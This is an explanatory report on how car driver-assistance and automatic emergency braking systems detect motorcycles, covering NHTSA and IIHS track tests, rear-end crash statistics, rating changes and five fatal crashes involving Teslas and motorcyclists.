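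Lidar can detect an object in the dark without a class name for it, but the software determines whether the car uses that information. Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Perception System Doesn't See Can Help It Understand* explains that self-driving software typically tries to match lidar points to a library of known objects. An object missing from the library can then be missed, much as a camera detector can miss cones that were not labelled in its training data.

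Researchers can avoid this by training directly on lidar measurements. *UnO* (Agro, Sykora and colleagues, 2024) trains a network without object labels to predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied and how that will change.

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, describes a commercial system with a similar purpose in *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026). Its main software identifies known kinds of object using lidar, radar and cameras. A second program, the Remainder Explainer, checks whether sensor returns that the main software could not classify come from a physical obstacle. Near El Paso, it detected a burnt-out trailer partly blocking the lane, and the lorry steered around it. Aurora had never included such an object in training. The company gives no figures for how often the program misses obstacles or reports ones that aren't there.

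### The cost of braking for nothing

A car that braked for every unexplained sensor return would brake too often. Software that processes ten frames a second handles 36,000 frames an hour, so a false obstacle in one frame out of 10,000 would cause three or four unnecessary stops an hour. Each stop could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision.

Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence threshold or waiting for more frames. Suppose the car in the stopping example first detects the object at 25 metres but waits for two more frames to confirm it. It travels another 3.9 metres in that time, which raises the impact speed from 46 to 53 km/h. Waiting also works less well if false alarms persist, and a shadow may look like a solid object for ten more frames after the first.

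Ceccarelli and Montecchi treat this as a conflict between safety and reliability. A detector that reports almost everything can find nearly every danger, but its false reports will keep interrupting the drive.

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. If failing to brake for a real obstacle is k times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake when the probability of a real obstacle exceeds 1 / (1 + k). With k = 99, the threshold is 1%, and with k = 9 it is 10%. A company that expects a human driver to catch most misses may choose a lower k, and so a higher threshold, than one whose car has no driver. Uber relied on its operator to catch misses, but in Tempe the operator was looking at her phone.

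Concern about false braking also limited early AEB systems. NHTSA cites a 2011 industry research project whose test systems could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles, poles or trees. One reason was that it was hard to make the systems brake for these obstacles without increasing false braking.

Being hit from behind is a real risk for automated cars. Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these 25 followed unnecessary braking.

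When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second delay, and it later reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. But it ran those tests at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, the car in the stopping example needs only about 15 metres to stop, so its software can decide whether to brake when the object is much closer.

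## Motorcycles in track tests and crash statistics

Manufacturers rarely publish their label lists, but testers can drive a production car at a motorcycle dummy and record whether the car brakes. This tests the whole system, from the camera to the brakes. If the car hits the dummy, the detector may have missed the dummy, the tracking or fusion software may have dropped the detection, or the car may have recognised the dummy and braked too late. A collision therefore doesn't show that motorcycles are missing from the car's label list.

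### Four cars and two motorcycle dummies

The most detailed recent tests come from NHTSA. In *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses*, Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues (2026) tested AEB on four cars. The Tesla Model 3 and Subaru Crosstrek detect objects ahead with cameras only, while the Toyota Corolla and Cadillac Lyriq each combine one camera with radar.

The researchers used soft motorcycle dummies from 4active Systems and AB Dynamics. They placed each dummy either in the centre of the car's path or offset to the left by a quarter of the car's width. All tests took place in daylight and good weather, with no other vehicles nearby. The driver held a steady speed, released the accelerator within half a second of hearing the collision warning and did not brake.

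In the tests with a stationary motorcycle, the researchers planned to raise each car's speed from 10 to 80 km/h in steps of 10. They planned five runs at each speed for the Crosstrek and Corolla, and two for the Lyriq and Model 3, plus a third if the car hit the dummy after losing at least half its speed. To protect the equipment, they ended a series after a hard impact or several lighter ones. They therefore did not test the Model 3 with a stationary motorcycle above 40 km/h.

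| Car | Sensors | Stationary motorcycle, centred | Stationary motorcycle, offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | cameras | avoided at 10 and 20 km/h, first hit at 30 | avoided at 10 and 20 km/h, first hit at 30 |
| Subaru Crosstrek | cameras | avoided from 10 to 60 km/h, hit in 6 of 7 runs at 70 | hit one dummy at 10 km/h, avoided both from 20 to 60, hit in all 6 runs at 70 |
| Toyota Corolla | camera and radar | avoided from 10 to 70 km/h, hit in 4 of 9 runs at 80 | avoided from 10 to 70 km/h, hit in all 6 runs at 80 |
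| Cadillac Lyriq | camera and radar | hit in 2 of 34 runs | hit in 5 of 36 runs |

In tests at 30 km/h, the Model 3 hit the motorcycle in 7 of 10 runs, at impact speeds between 1 and 14 km/h. It braked before each collision, but too late. The Lyriq's seven collisions were spread across test speeds between 10 and 80 km/h, and at each of those speeds it also stopped in time in other runs.

At 10 km/h, the Crosstrek hit the offset 4active dummy three times without slowing down, yet avoided the AB Dynamics dummy in all five runs under the same conditions. It also avoided the 4active dummy when that dummy was centred. A missing motorcycle class wouldn't by itself explain a failure limited to one dummy, one position and one speed.

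### Braking early enough

A faster car must start braking earlier, in time as well as distance. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before the expected impact. With braking of 7 m/s², this is 0.6 seconds at 30 km/h, 1.2 seconds at 60 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 80 km/h.

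The Corolla and Lyriq generally started braking at a longer time to collision as their speed rose. The Crosstrek did so up to 60 km/h, but at 70 km/h it usually braked slightly later than at 60, and it began to hit the motorcycle regularly. When the Model 3 approached the offset motorcycle, it started braking at a shorter time to collision as its speed rose from 10 to 30 km/h.

The researchers also had the cars approach a motorcycle moving at a steady 20 km/h. The Crosstrek, Corolla and Lyriq avoided it in every run, at speeds up to 80 km/h. The Model 3 avoided it at speeds up to 60 km/h, a closing speed of 40 km/h, but hit it in 7 of 10 runs at 70 km/h. The Model 3 avoided the moving motorcycle at a higher closing speed than it managed with a stationary one.

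In five of the runs that the Model 3 completed without contact, it never braked harder than 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The Model 3 is electric and slows when the driver releases the accelerator, which probably helped it avoid contact. A run without a collision is therefore not always evidence of strong emergency braking.

### When the motorcycle ahead brakes

In another set of tests, the car followed 12 or 40 metres behind the motorcycle at the same speed until the motorcycle braked to a stop. The table shows the results at 50 km/h with moderate motorcycle braking of 0.3 g. It combines both dummies and both positions, and the impact speeds are relative to the motorcycle.

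| Car | Gap of 12 m | Gap of 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | avoided in all 8 runs | hit in all 5 runs, at 15–38 km/h |
| Subaru Crosstrek | hit in 12 of 13 runs, at 5–13 km/h | avoided in all 20 runs |
| Toyota Corolla | hit in 5 of 19 runs, at 9–28 km/h | hit in 1 of 20 runs, at 48 km/h |
| Cadillac Lyriq | hit in 1 of 9 runs, at 3 km/h | avoided in all 8 runs |

A larger gap gives the car more time, but it also allows a more violent collision. If the car never slowed, it would close a 12-metre gap in 2.9 seconds and hit the motorcycle at about 30 km/h, because the motorcycle would still be moving. With a 40-metre gap, the motorcycle would have stopped by the time the car was 7 metres behind it, and the car would hit it at the full 50 km/h. The end of the longer approach therefore resembles the test with a stationary motorcycle, which the Model 3 also failed at lower speeds than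 the other cars.

The Corolla, which had avoided every stationary motorcycle at up to 70 km/h, had some of the worst collisions in these tests. When the motorcycle braked from 50 km/h 40 metres ahead of it, the Corolla avoided the 4active dummy in all 20 runs, including those with harder braking of 0.5 g. But it hit the AB Dynamics dummy five times, at 47.5 to 49.4 km/h, having barely slowed. In one of these runs it began to brake 0.03 seconds before impact. In a test from 80 km/h, it hit the same dummy at 69.7 km/h.

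All four cars gave a collision warning in every run, including those in which the Corolla barely braked. Some part of the Corolla's software had therefore detected a hazard, but the car didn't brake in time. The system may need stronger evidence to brake than to warn, but the tests don't show whether that was the cause.

The dummies may also have contributed. Before the tests, Forkenbrock and colleagues measured how strongly each one reflected radar and compared the readings with the limits in an international standard for motorcycle dummies. Most readings were within the limits, but the rest were too high for the 4active dummy and too low for the AB Dynamics dummy. Taking a dummy apart and rebuilding it also changed the readings. For one 4active motorcycle, 100% of readings were within the limits at first, then 79.5% and 83.8% after two rebuilds on the same day.

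A weak reflection could matter to a car that uses radar, but Forkenbrock and colleagues found no consistent effect of the choice of dummy across the four cars. They say the differences arose in particular combinations of car and test, for unknown reasons. They had too few repeated runs to test for statistical significance.

### Why four cars can't show which sensors work best

In the tests with a stationary motorcycle, the two cars with radar did better than the two without. If sensor type made no difference and the four cars ranked in random order, the radar cars would still take the top two places one time in six, because four cars can form six different pairs and only one of those is the radar pair.

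The cars also differ in more than their sensors. The Crosstrek and Model 3 both rely on cameras, but the Crosstrek avoided stationary motorcycles at speeds up to 60 km/h, apart from its failure at 10 km/h, while the Model 3 began to hit them at 30 km/h. The two cars have different camera arrangements, software and rules for when to brake. Across all the cars, weight during the tests ranged from about 1.6 tonnes for the Corolla to 2.8 tonnes for the Lyriq, and brakes and tyres also differed.

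The tests with a braking motorcycle don't support a simple ranking by sensor either. At 50 km/h with a 40-metre gap, the camera-only Crosstrek avoided the motorcycle in all 40 runs across both levels of motorcycle braking, while the Corolla had its five near-full-speed collisions. The tests were also run in daylight and good weather, so they left out the conditions in which radar should help most, such as fog and darkness.

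These results can't settle the dispute over camera-only driving because they don't isolate the effect of radar. Testers could do that by running the same car with its radar on and off, using software trained for each arrangement. NHTSA also warns readers against drawing conclusions from the report about the safety of the models tested. The results apply only to the software installed at the time, and the researchers switched off automatic updates where they could.

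Forkenbrock and colleagues report that, according to Subaru's manual, the Crosstrek's emergency braking works below 100 km/h for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, and below 160 km/h otherwise. The software must therefore distinguish motorcycles from cars in some way, but it is unclear from the manual whether it uses a separate motorcycle class, a broader class for two-wheelers or a rule based on size.

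### How the same cars respond to a car ahead

To find out whether motorcycles are a particular problem, testers need to compare them with cars under the same conditions. The tests in the 2026 NHTSA report didn't include a car dummy, but some other studies did.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body supported by insurers, worked with Transport Canada to test forward collision warning (FCW). Researchers drove five 2021 and 2022 models, from Acura, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo, towards 19 stationary vehicles and dummies at 50, 60 and 70 km/h.

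According to IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023), five car models gave a warning in about 9 of 10 runs with the standard car dummy, but in only about 7 of 10 with the two motorcycle dummies. All five had earned the institute's highest rating in its earlier test, which used only a car dummy.

The systems also warned in fewer than 8 of 10 runs with a school bus, a fire engine and two kinds of large trailer, so a motorcycle's small size can't fully explain the weak responses to vehicles other than cars. David Kidd, who led the study, suggested that the unusual dimensions of very large vehicles confuse the software. A system tuned mainly to cars could have trouble with both motorcycles and very large vehicles, but the results don't show how the manufacturers trained or tuned these systems.

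*The Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems* (2024), which reports the same tests, adds that warnings for vehicles other than passenger cars also came later. The researchers treated two targets as equivalent if the share of runs with a warning differed by no more than 20 percentage points and the average warning time by no more than 0.23 seconds. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 4.5 metres in that time. Motorcycle dummies from different companies were not always equivalent, even when they represented the same vehicle. A good result with one dummy is therefore limited evidence of how a system would respond to another dummy or a real motorcycle.

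NHTSA had found even larger differences between models in older tests. *Testing of Forward Collision Warning in Response to Motorcycle Targets* (Greenwood, 2021) reports results for eleven 2020 models driven at 72 km/h. The cars warned in time in 76 of 77 runs when the motorcycle was moving at 32 km/h in the centre of the lane, but in only 41 of 72 when it was stationary. In the stationary test, three models warned in time in all seven of their runs, while two gave no warning before the driver had to abandon the run.

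One of those two models did warn in time in all seven runs when the motorcycle stood 2 metres behind a parked car. However, the system may have reacted to the car without recognising the motorcycle. The models in Greenwood's tests are now six years old, so the figures are a limited guide to new cars.

A later NHTSA programme compared car targets with two-wheeled ones. Ricketts's *Assessment of Light Vehicle ADAS in Response to Two Wheeled Vehicles* describes a plan to test automatic braking by day and night, including with a motorcycle standing 2 metres behind a car. *Assessment of Light-Vehicle ADAS Crash Avoidance Technologies in Response to 2-Wheeled Vehicles* (2025) reports results for five vehicles, some with cameras only and some with cameras and radar. The vehicles generally avoided the car dummy at higher speeds than they avoided motorcycles and bicycles. The researchers found no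 other consistent pattern across the systems.

### Rear-end crashes on public roads

Crash records show whether the weaker response on test tracks also occurs in traffic. *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes* (Cicchino and Kidd, 2023) examined more than 160,000 crashes in 18 US states between 2017 and 2021 in which a passenger vehicle from model years 2016 to 2020 rear-ended another vehicle. It compared models on which AEB and FCW were standard with models on which neither was available.

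| Vehicle struck | Crashes, with AEB and FCW | Crashes, without | Reduction in crash rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicle | 37,380 | 120,038 | 53% | 53–54% |
| Motorcycle | 142 | 360 | 41% | 27–53% |
| Medium or heavy truck | 1,165 | 2,828 | 38% | 34–43% |

The systems prevent about 53% of expected rear-end crashes when the vehicle ahead is a passenger vehicle, and about 41% when it is a motorcycle.

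To calculate the reductions, the researchers first divided the crash counts by the number of years that vehicles of each type had been registered. This step alone would give reductions of 62% for passenger vehicles and 52% for motorcycles. They then used Poisson regression, a statistical model, to adjust for differences in state, year, make, model year, vehicle class and engine type.

In the model, having AEB and FCW multiplies the crash rate by e^β, where β is an estimated coefficient. For motorcycles, β is about −0.53, which gives a factor of 0.59, or a 41% reduction. For passenger vehicles, β is about −0.76, which gives a factor of 0.47, or a 53% reduction.

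The estimate for motorcycles is much less certain, because only 502 of the crashes involved one. If the systems were equally effective for motorcycles and passenger vehicles, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 3% of the time. For crashes with fatal or serious injuries, the reduction was instead larger for motorcycles (62%) than for passenger vehicles (51%). But that comparison includes only 66 motorcycle crashes, too few to tell whether the systems work better, worse or equally well in severe crashes.

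Drivers who choose cars with these systems may also be more careful than other drivers, and the study couldn't fully adjust for this. Careful driving should reduce crashes with both kinds of vehicle, so it could inflate both estimates but may not explain the gap between them. Cicchino and Kidd also note that motorcyclists ride more in warm weather, but the study measured exposure in years of registration, which doesn't show when or where each car was driven.

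Passenger vehicles hit motorcycles from behind in roughly 5,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States. The systems could prevent about 500 more of these crashes if every passenger vehicle had them and they worked as well for motorcycles as for passenger vehicles. Few rear-end crashes involve motorcycles, but those that do are unusually deadly. A motorcycle is the vehicle struck in about 11% of fatal rear-end crashes.

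Rear-end crashes are only part of the danger to motorcyclists. In over a quarter of two-vehicle motorcycle crashes, the other vehicle turns left in front of the motorcycle. Its camera would view the motorcycle from the front or side, often while both vehicles are moving. A car could do well in every test described here and still fail to react to a motorcycle when turning left.

### What happened when ratings included motorcycles

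From 2013 to 2022, IIHS rated automatic braking by driving cars at a stationary car dummy at 20 and 40 km/h. IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025) says these conditions represented less than 3% of the police-reported crashes that the technology might prevent. By the end of 2022, every car tested was earning the top rating, so the test no longer gave manufacturers a reason to improve.

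Cicchino and Kidd argue that testing with a car dummy encourages manufacturers to optimise their systems for cars. Crash frequency would give them the same incentive, since 97% of the vehicles that passenger vehicles hit from behind are other passenger vehicles. A manufacturer could greatly reduce its total number of crashes while making little progress on motorcycles.

In 2024, IIHS published the first ratings from a new test run at 50, 60 and 70 km/h. The targets are a car dummy and a motorcycle dummy, each tested in centred and offset positions, and a real lorry trailer. Cars earn points for slowing before impact and for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before the expected collision. At 70 km/h, a car 2.1 seconds from collision is about 41 metres from the target, only 4 metres more than the stopping distance in the earlier example.

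A vehicle cannot earn a "good" rating without responding to motorcycles. The maximum score is 54 points, of which 24 come from the motorcycle tests, 24 from the car tests and 6 from the trailer. A vehicle with full points for cars and trailers but none for motorcycles would score 30 and be rated "marginal", since "acceptable" starts at 37 points and "good" at 49. The same vehicle could have earned the highest rating under the original test.

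If a manufacturer says that its system does not detect motorcycles, IIHS tests only the warning, not the braking, with the motorcycle dummy. Such a vehicle can get at most 36 points, one short of "acceptable". It isn't clear from the manufacturer's statement whether motorcycles were missing from the training labels or the company chose not to let the car brake for them.

The results have varied widely between groups of vehicles.

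| Ratings published | Vehicles | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10 small SUVs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| February 2025 | 30 cars, SUVs and pickups | 16 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 11 cargo vans and heavy pickups | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The Subaru Forester was the only small SUV with a good rating in IIHS (2024). It avoided the motorcycle in tests at 50 and 60 km/h, and in tests at 70 km/h it slowed by an average of about 48 km/h before hitting it. The Chevrolet Equinox, rated poor, warned in time for the car dummy and the trailer, but in most motorcycle tests it warned too late or not at all and barely slowed down.

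IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating ten months later, counting the better system where a manufacturer offered two. Most of the good-rated vehicles stopped in time in most of the motorcycle tests. One of them, the Cadillac Lyriq, also avoided most collisions with a stationary motorcycle in NHTSA's tests.

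The motorcycle remained the most common problem for vehicles with lower ratings. Every vehicle rated acceptable hit it in the 70 km/h tests, some while still travelling at more than 40 km/h. Every vehicle rated poor hit the centred motorcycle at 50 km/h, the lowest speed in the test.

IIHS credits its tougher test for the improvement, which is consistent with the timing and with manufacturers' commercial interest in good ratings. But the first group included only small SUVs, while the second included luxury cars, larger SUVs and pickups, so the difference may partly reflect which vehicles IIHS chose. Some manufacturers may also have been working on detecting motorcycles before the IIHS test existed, since other organisations had already added motorcycles to their tests.

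The first IIHS crash-prevention ratings for work vehicles are further evidence that ratings matter. IIHS (2026) tested 11 cargo vans and heavy pickups, and only two earned a good or acceptable rating. The systems struggled most with the motorcycle dummy, and several neither warned nor slowed in most of those runs. Two of the vans had no automatic braking. Other differences between work vehicles and passenger cars could explain some of the weak results, but the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter's good rating shows that a large van can pass.

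### The US rule and European ratings

The US rule on automatic braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in final form in May 2024, does not use a motorcycle dummy. According to Forkenbrock and colleagues, the agency's tests of how a car responds to a vehicle ahead use a dummy that represents a passenger car. A manufacturer could therefore pass those tests with a system that does not respond to motorcycles.

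NHTSA adapted the tests it published in 2026 from the rule's own tests, which have a stationary, slower-moving or braking vehicle ahead. Forkenbrock and colleagues conclude that testers can run them accurately with motorcycle dummies. The tests with a motorcycle braking from 80 km/h were the hardest to run. The dummy often leaned over or came loose from its platform, so the researchers had to abandon many runs. This makes it harder in practice to add the most demanding tests to a rule, but it does not affect tests with a stationary motorcycle.

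Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, and its Australasian counterpart both include motorcycles in their tests of automatic braking. 4active Systems describes its motorcycle dummy as the approved one for Euro NCAP's 2023 tests. The ratings are not legal requirements, but a manufacturer that wants a high score has to make its cars respond to motorcycles. The US government does not require such a test, but American motorcyclists may still benefit if the manufacturer sells the same model with the same software there.

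## Fatal motorcycle crashes with driver assistance switched on

Five US crashes since 2022 have enough public detail to compare. Each involved a Tesla and killed a motorcyclist. On a test track, engineers can measure exactly when a car starts to brake for a motorcycle dummy, but after a fatal crash investigators have to work this out from witnesses, wreckage and data that often only the manufacturer can read.

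Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and drives on city streets.

| Crash | Time and light | Road | Vehicles | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, California, 7 July 2022 | 4:47 a.m., dark | motorway carpool lane | Model Y, Yamaha V-Star | unconfirmed in August 2022 |
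| Draper, Utah, 24 July 2022 | 1:09 a.m., dark | motorway carpool lane | Model 3, Harley-Davidson | Autopilot, according to the driver |
| Boca Raton, Florida, 26 August 2022 | 2:11 a.m., night | street, near a traffic light | Model 3, Kawasaki Vulcan S | Autopilot, according to the sheriff's report |
| Near Seattle, Washington, 19 April 2024 | 3:42 p.m., clear daylight | highway in stop-and-go traffic | Model S, Yamaha YZF-R6 | FSD, according to the car's data |
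| Moraine, Ohio, 23 July 2025 | about 8:15 p.m., before sunset | intersection | Model X, three-wheeled motorcycle | Autopilot or FSD, if a journalist matched the records correctly |

Officials have described how the car reacted in two of these crashes, in Draper and near Seattle. In both, the car detected a hazard and braked.

### The crash near Seattle

Detectives used a search warrant to get the car's data from Tesla. According to Washington State Patrol's *Case Summary*, the driver switched on FSD at 3:40 p.m., in stop-and-go traffic moving at 6 to 10 km/h. At 3:41 the car sounded a warning because it detected no hands on the steering wheel. At 3:42 the driver pressed the accelerator, which overrode the speed the system had chosen. The car gave another warning, detected a potential collision and applied automatic emergency braking, but the driver's foot on the accelerator overrode that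 as well.

The car ran over the motorcycle and its rider, who was stopped in traffic. The accelerator stayed at 95–100% for ten seconds after the collision. The driver told police he had been looking at his phone. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who reviewed the investigation documents for NPR, blamed the crash directly on the driver's lack of engagement, according to MPR News' *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes* (2025).

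The data don't show whether FSD would have stopped behind the motorcycle on its own, because the driver was already overriding its speed control. The police summary doesn't include the distance to the motorcycle when the car detected the potential collision. With the delay and braking assumed in the earlier stopping example, a car travelling at 10 km/h needs only about 2 metres to stop, so even a late detection could have left enough room.

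The rider's family has sued Tesla. According to Carscoops, their lawyers say Tesla has long known that Autopilot "struggles to identify motorcycles and other small vehicles". But they say there is evidence that the driver disabled or ignored collision alerts, which implies that the car had detected something. When CarComplaints published *Lawsuit*, police had arrested the driver on suspicion of vehicular homicide, but prosecutors had not charged him.

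### The other four crashes

In Draper, the rider crossed a double white line into the carpool lane and slowed down, and the Tesla hit the motorcycle from behind. The family's lawsuit puts the car's speed at 75 to 80 mph (about 120 to 130 km/h). According to the district attorney's account in KVIA's *'Self-driving' cars are changing Utah roads*, a story by The Salt Lake Tribune, investigators learned that the car had detected the motorcycle and tried to stop nearly a second before the driver braked, but it couldn't slow down fast enough. Prosecutors filed no charges.

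The district attorney, Sim Gill, said the system reacted sooner than a human could have. The reported data support only the claim that it reacted sooner than this driver, who was tired, according to the lawsuit. They also don't show how long the motorcycle had been visible before the car braked. Each extra second of braking at 7 m/s² cuts a car's speed by about 25 km/h. The rider's parents argue that the cameras should have identified the motorcycle as a hazard, according to Claims Journal (2024). Gill was deciding whether to bring criminal charges, which require stronger proof than a civil claim.

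The Boca Raton crash is weak evidence about detection. The sheriff's report said Autopilot was in use, according to RideApart's *Tesla Autopilot Involvement Suspected In Third Motorcyclist Death In 2022*. But the car's computer recorded 100% acceleration and a speed of 104 mph (167 km/h) as it approached the motorcycle, which was slowing for a traffic light. Full acceleration suggests the driver was pressing the pedal, which can override the car's braking. Boca Post's *Boca Raton Lawyer Facing Charges For Last Year's Deadly DUI Crash* (2023) adds that he had a blood alcohol level of 0.211, more than two and a half times Florida's limit. He pleaded guilty to vehicular homicide in December 2024, according to The Florida Bar's *Notice of Determination or Judgment of Guilt* (2024).

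When Insurance Journal covered the Riverside crash in August 2022, police were still investigating whether Autopilot had been on. NHTSA had already opened a special investigation (BusinessLIVE, 2022). That October, Krisher (2022), in *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths*, found four motorcycle crashes among the recent deaths in NHTSA's driver-assistance data, including one in California. The California crash is probably the one in Riverside, but an entry in the data doesn't prove that a system was on. The same batch included a fatal crash of a Ford pickup that Ford later determined did not have its partially automated driving system.

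A journalist inferred the link between the Moraine crash and driver assistance. Local news reports described the car only as a sedan. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla's own data confirms*, matched the crash to a report Tesla filed with NHTSA about a Model X travelling at 49 mph (79 km/h). In that report, Tesla marked the driver assistance system as "Verified Engaged" but withheld which system it was.

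If the match is right, driver assistance was on shortly before the crash, but it may have been off at impact, because the reporting rule covers any use in the previous 30 seconds. At 79 km/h, a car travels more than 650 metres in that time. The police had not announced a cause when the local reports appeared, so it is unclear whether the car or the motorcycle should have given way.

### What could have gone wrong

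A fatal collision with driver assistance on has several possible explanations, and different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The car did not detect the motorcycle | video in which the motorcycle is visible, but no tracked object at that position in the software's log |
| The car misjudged the distance | a tracked object whose logged distance differs greatly from a reconstruction of the crash |
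| The car detected the motorcycle but responded too late or too weakly | accurate tracking well before the car braked |
| The driver overrode the system | accelerator or steering input that cancelled the car's response |
| The driver was not paying attention | hands-off warnings, cabin video or phone records |

Several explanations can apply to one crash. Inattention explains why a driver didn't step in, but not why the driver needed to. In the crash near Seattle, the data support both inattention and an override. In the Draper crash, the data rule out a complete failure to detect the motorcycle but fit either late detection or a misjudged distance.

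None of the official findings in these five cases attributes the crash to a missing label. To show that a car's label set lacked motorcycles, investigators would need the list of classes or the detector's raw scores for each frame, in addition to proof that the car never detected the motorcycle.

Tesla holds most of this evidence. Police can demand it with a warrant, as they did near Seattle, and families can demand it in a civil suit. In a Florida case involving a parked SUV rather than a motorcycle, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the Tesla's data and video showed Autopilot had detected the SUV but failed to warn the driver (Fortune, 2025). The driver admitted that his phone had distracted him, but in August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible and awarded more than $240 million (Michigan Public, 2025).

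### The tail-light hypothesis

One popular theory is that some motorcycles have low, close-set tail lights that a camera can mistake at night for those of a distant car. A commenter in the forum thread *Self-Driving Teslas Are Fatally Striking Motorcyclists More Than Any Other Brand* recalls this theory and applies it mainly to Harley-Davidsons, but a forum comment is not evidence that the theory is true.

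Software could plausibly mistake the two lights of a nearby motorcycle for those of a distant car. Two lights a distance W apart, seen from a distance Z, are separated by an angle of about W/Z radians. If a motorcycle 30 metres ahead has lights 0.3 metres apart, and the software classifies them as a car's lights 1.5 metres apart, it would estimate the distance as 30 × 1.5 / 0.3 = 150 metres.

The position of the lights in the image should also help the system avoid mistaking a nearby motorcycle for a distant car. On a flat road, motorcycle lights 0.6 metres above the ground and 30 metres away appear about 1.5 degrees below the horizon to a camera mounted at 1.4 metres. A car's lights 0.8 metres above the ground and 150 metres away would appear only about 0.2 degrees below it. This difference counts against the theory, unless a hill or dip distorts the distance estimate.

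The other cue is how fast the lights move apart in the image as the car approaches. If the real gap is 30 metres and closing at 15 metres per second, the car has 2 seconds before impact. Software that overestimates the distance fivefold from the spacing of the lights will also overestimate the closing speed fivefold, so it will still calculate 2 seconds (150 metres at 75 metres per second). Its estimate of the time left would be badly wrong only if it ignored this cue. For example, if it assumed a normal closing speed of 15 metres per second, it would calculate 10 seconds.

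The three crashes in 2022 all happened at night and involved cruisers, the style of motorcycle that Harley-Davidson is known for. These similarities may have made the theory more popular. The late braking in Draper is consistent with the theory, but also with late detection. The crash near Seattle, however, involved a sports motorcycle in daylight. Testers could check the theory by approaching the same dummy at night with different tail lights and logging the distance the software estimates. NHTSA's 2026 track tests took place in daylight, so they can't confirm the theory or rule it out.

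Radar or lidar could correct such an error. After the 2022 crashes, safety advocates argued that removing radar had made Tesla's cars worse at detecting objects in the dark, according to Insurance Journal.

### Crash reports with the details removed

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of impact. At first, these were crashes that involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or that led to a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a tow.

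Tesla withholds the parts of these reports that would be most useful for explaining a crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla blacks out the written description in 99.9% of them. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the car was on a road where the system was approved for use, calling this confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions.

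The public can still see the city, month, vehicle model, type of road, speed and time. Lambert compares these with local news stories to identify individual crashes, as in Moraine. Full written descriptions would make this guesswork unnecessary, but they wouldn't replace the video and tracking data needed to tell the explanations apart.

Tesla's former vice president of policy, Rohan Patel, told NPR that the published crash data lack context and mislead the public about Tesla's safety. Tesla has many more cars using driver assistance than its competitors and collects more data from them, so it reports more crashes. This is a good reason not to rank companies by their number of reports, but it does not justify withholding the crash descriptions.

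### What NHTSA has investigated

NHTSA's largest completed investigation of Autopilot focused on whether drivers were paying attention and did not treat motorcycles as a separate category. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes but excludes 489 from further analysis, for reasons such as too little data or the other vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In the other 256, the Tesla left the road. Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen driver warnings.

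A newer investigation, PE24031, covers the FSD crashes mentioned earlier, which happened in sun glare, fog and dust. It began with the four crashes listed in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall but is not a finding of a defect. By then it had identified nine crashes. The investigation mainly concerns whether FSD detects when visibility is poor for its cameras and warns the driver in time. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla estimated that an update to its software for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes.

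Tesla's records also show other crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are direct evidence of missed detections in a production system, but NHTSA links them to visibility and doesn't sort them by vehicle type. The agency also mentions "labeling limitations", which concern how Tesla catalogued its crash records, not the object labels used to train its detector.

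The two motorcycle crashes with the best evidence about the car's response don't fit this investigation. The crash near Seattle happened in clear daylight, and the driver in the Draper crash reported using Autopilot, not FSD. But NHTSA said in 2024 that it was gathering information about the Seattle-area crash, according to ABC News' *US road safety agency will look into fatal crash near Seattle*.

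### Why a count of deaths isn't a rate

Futurism reports that the website FuelArc counted five motorcyclist deaths in NHTSA's data since 2022, all in crashes with Teslas. The count doesn't include how far each company's cars drove with driver assistance on, so it isn't enough to conclude that Tesla's systems are more dangerous to motorcyclists than other companies' systems.

Companies with equally safe systems can record very different numbers of motorcyclist deaths because their customers drive different distances. Suppose every system caused one motorcyclist death per billion miles. A company whose customers drove five billion miles would expect five deaths. One whose customers drove 200 million miles would expect 0.2 and would have an 82% chance of recording none.

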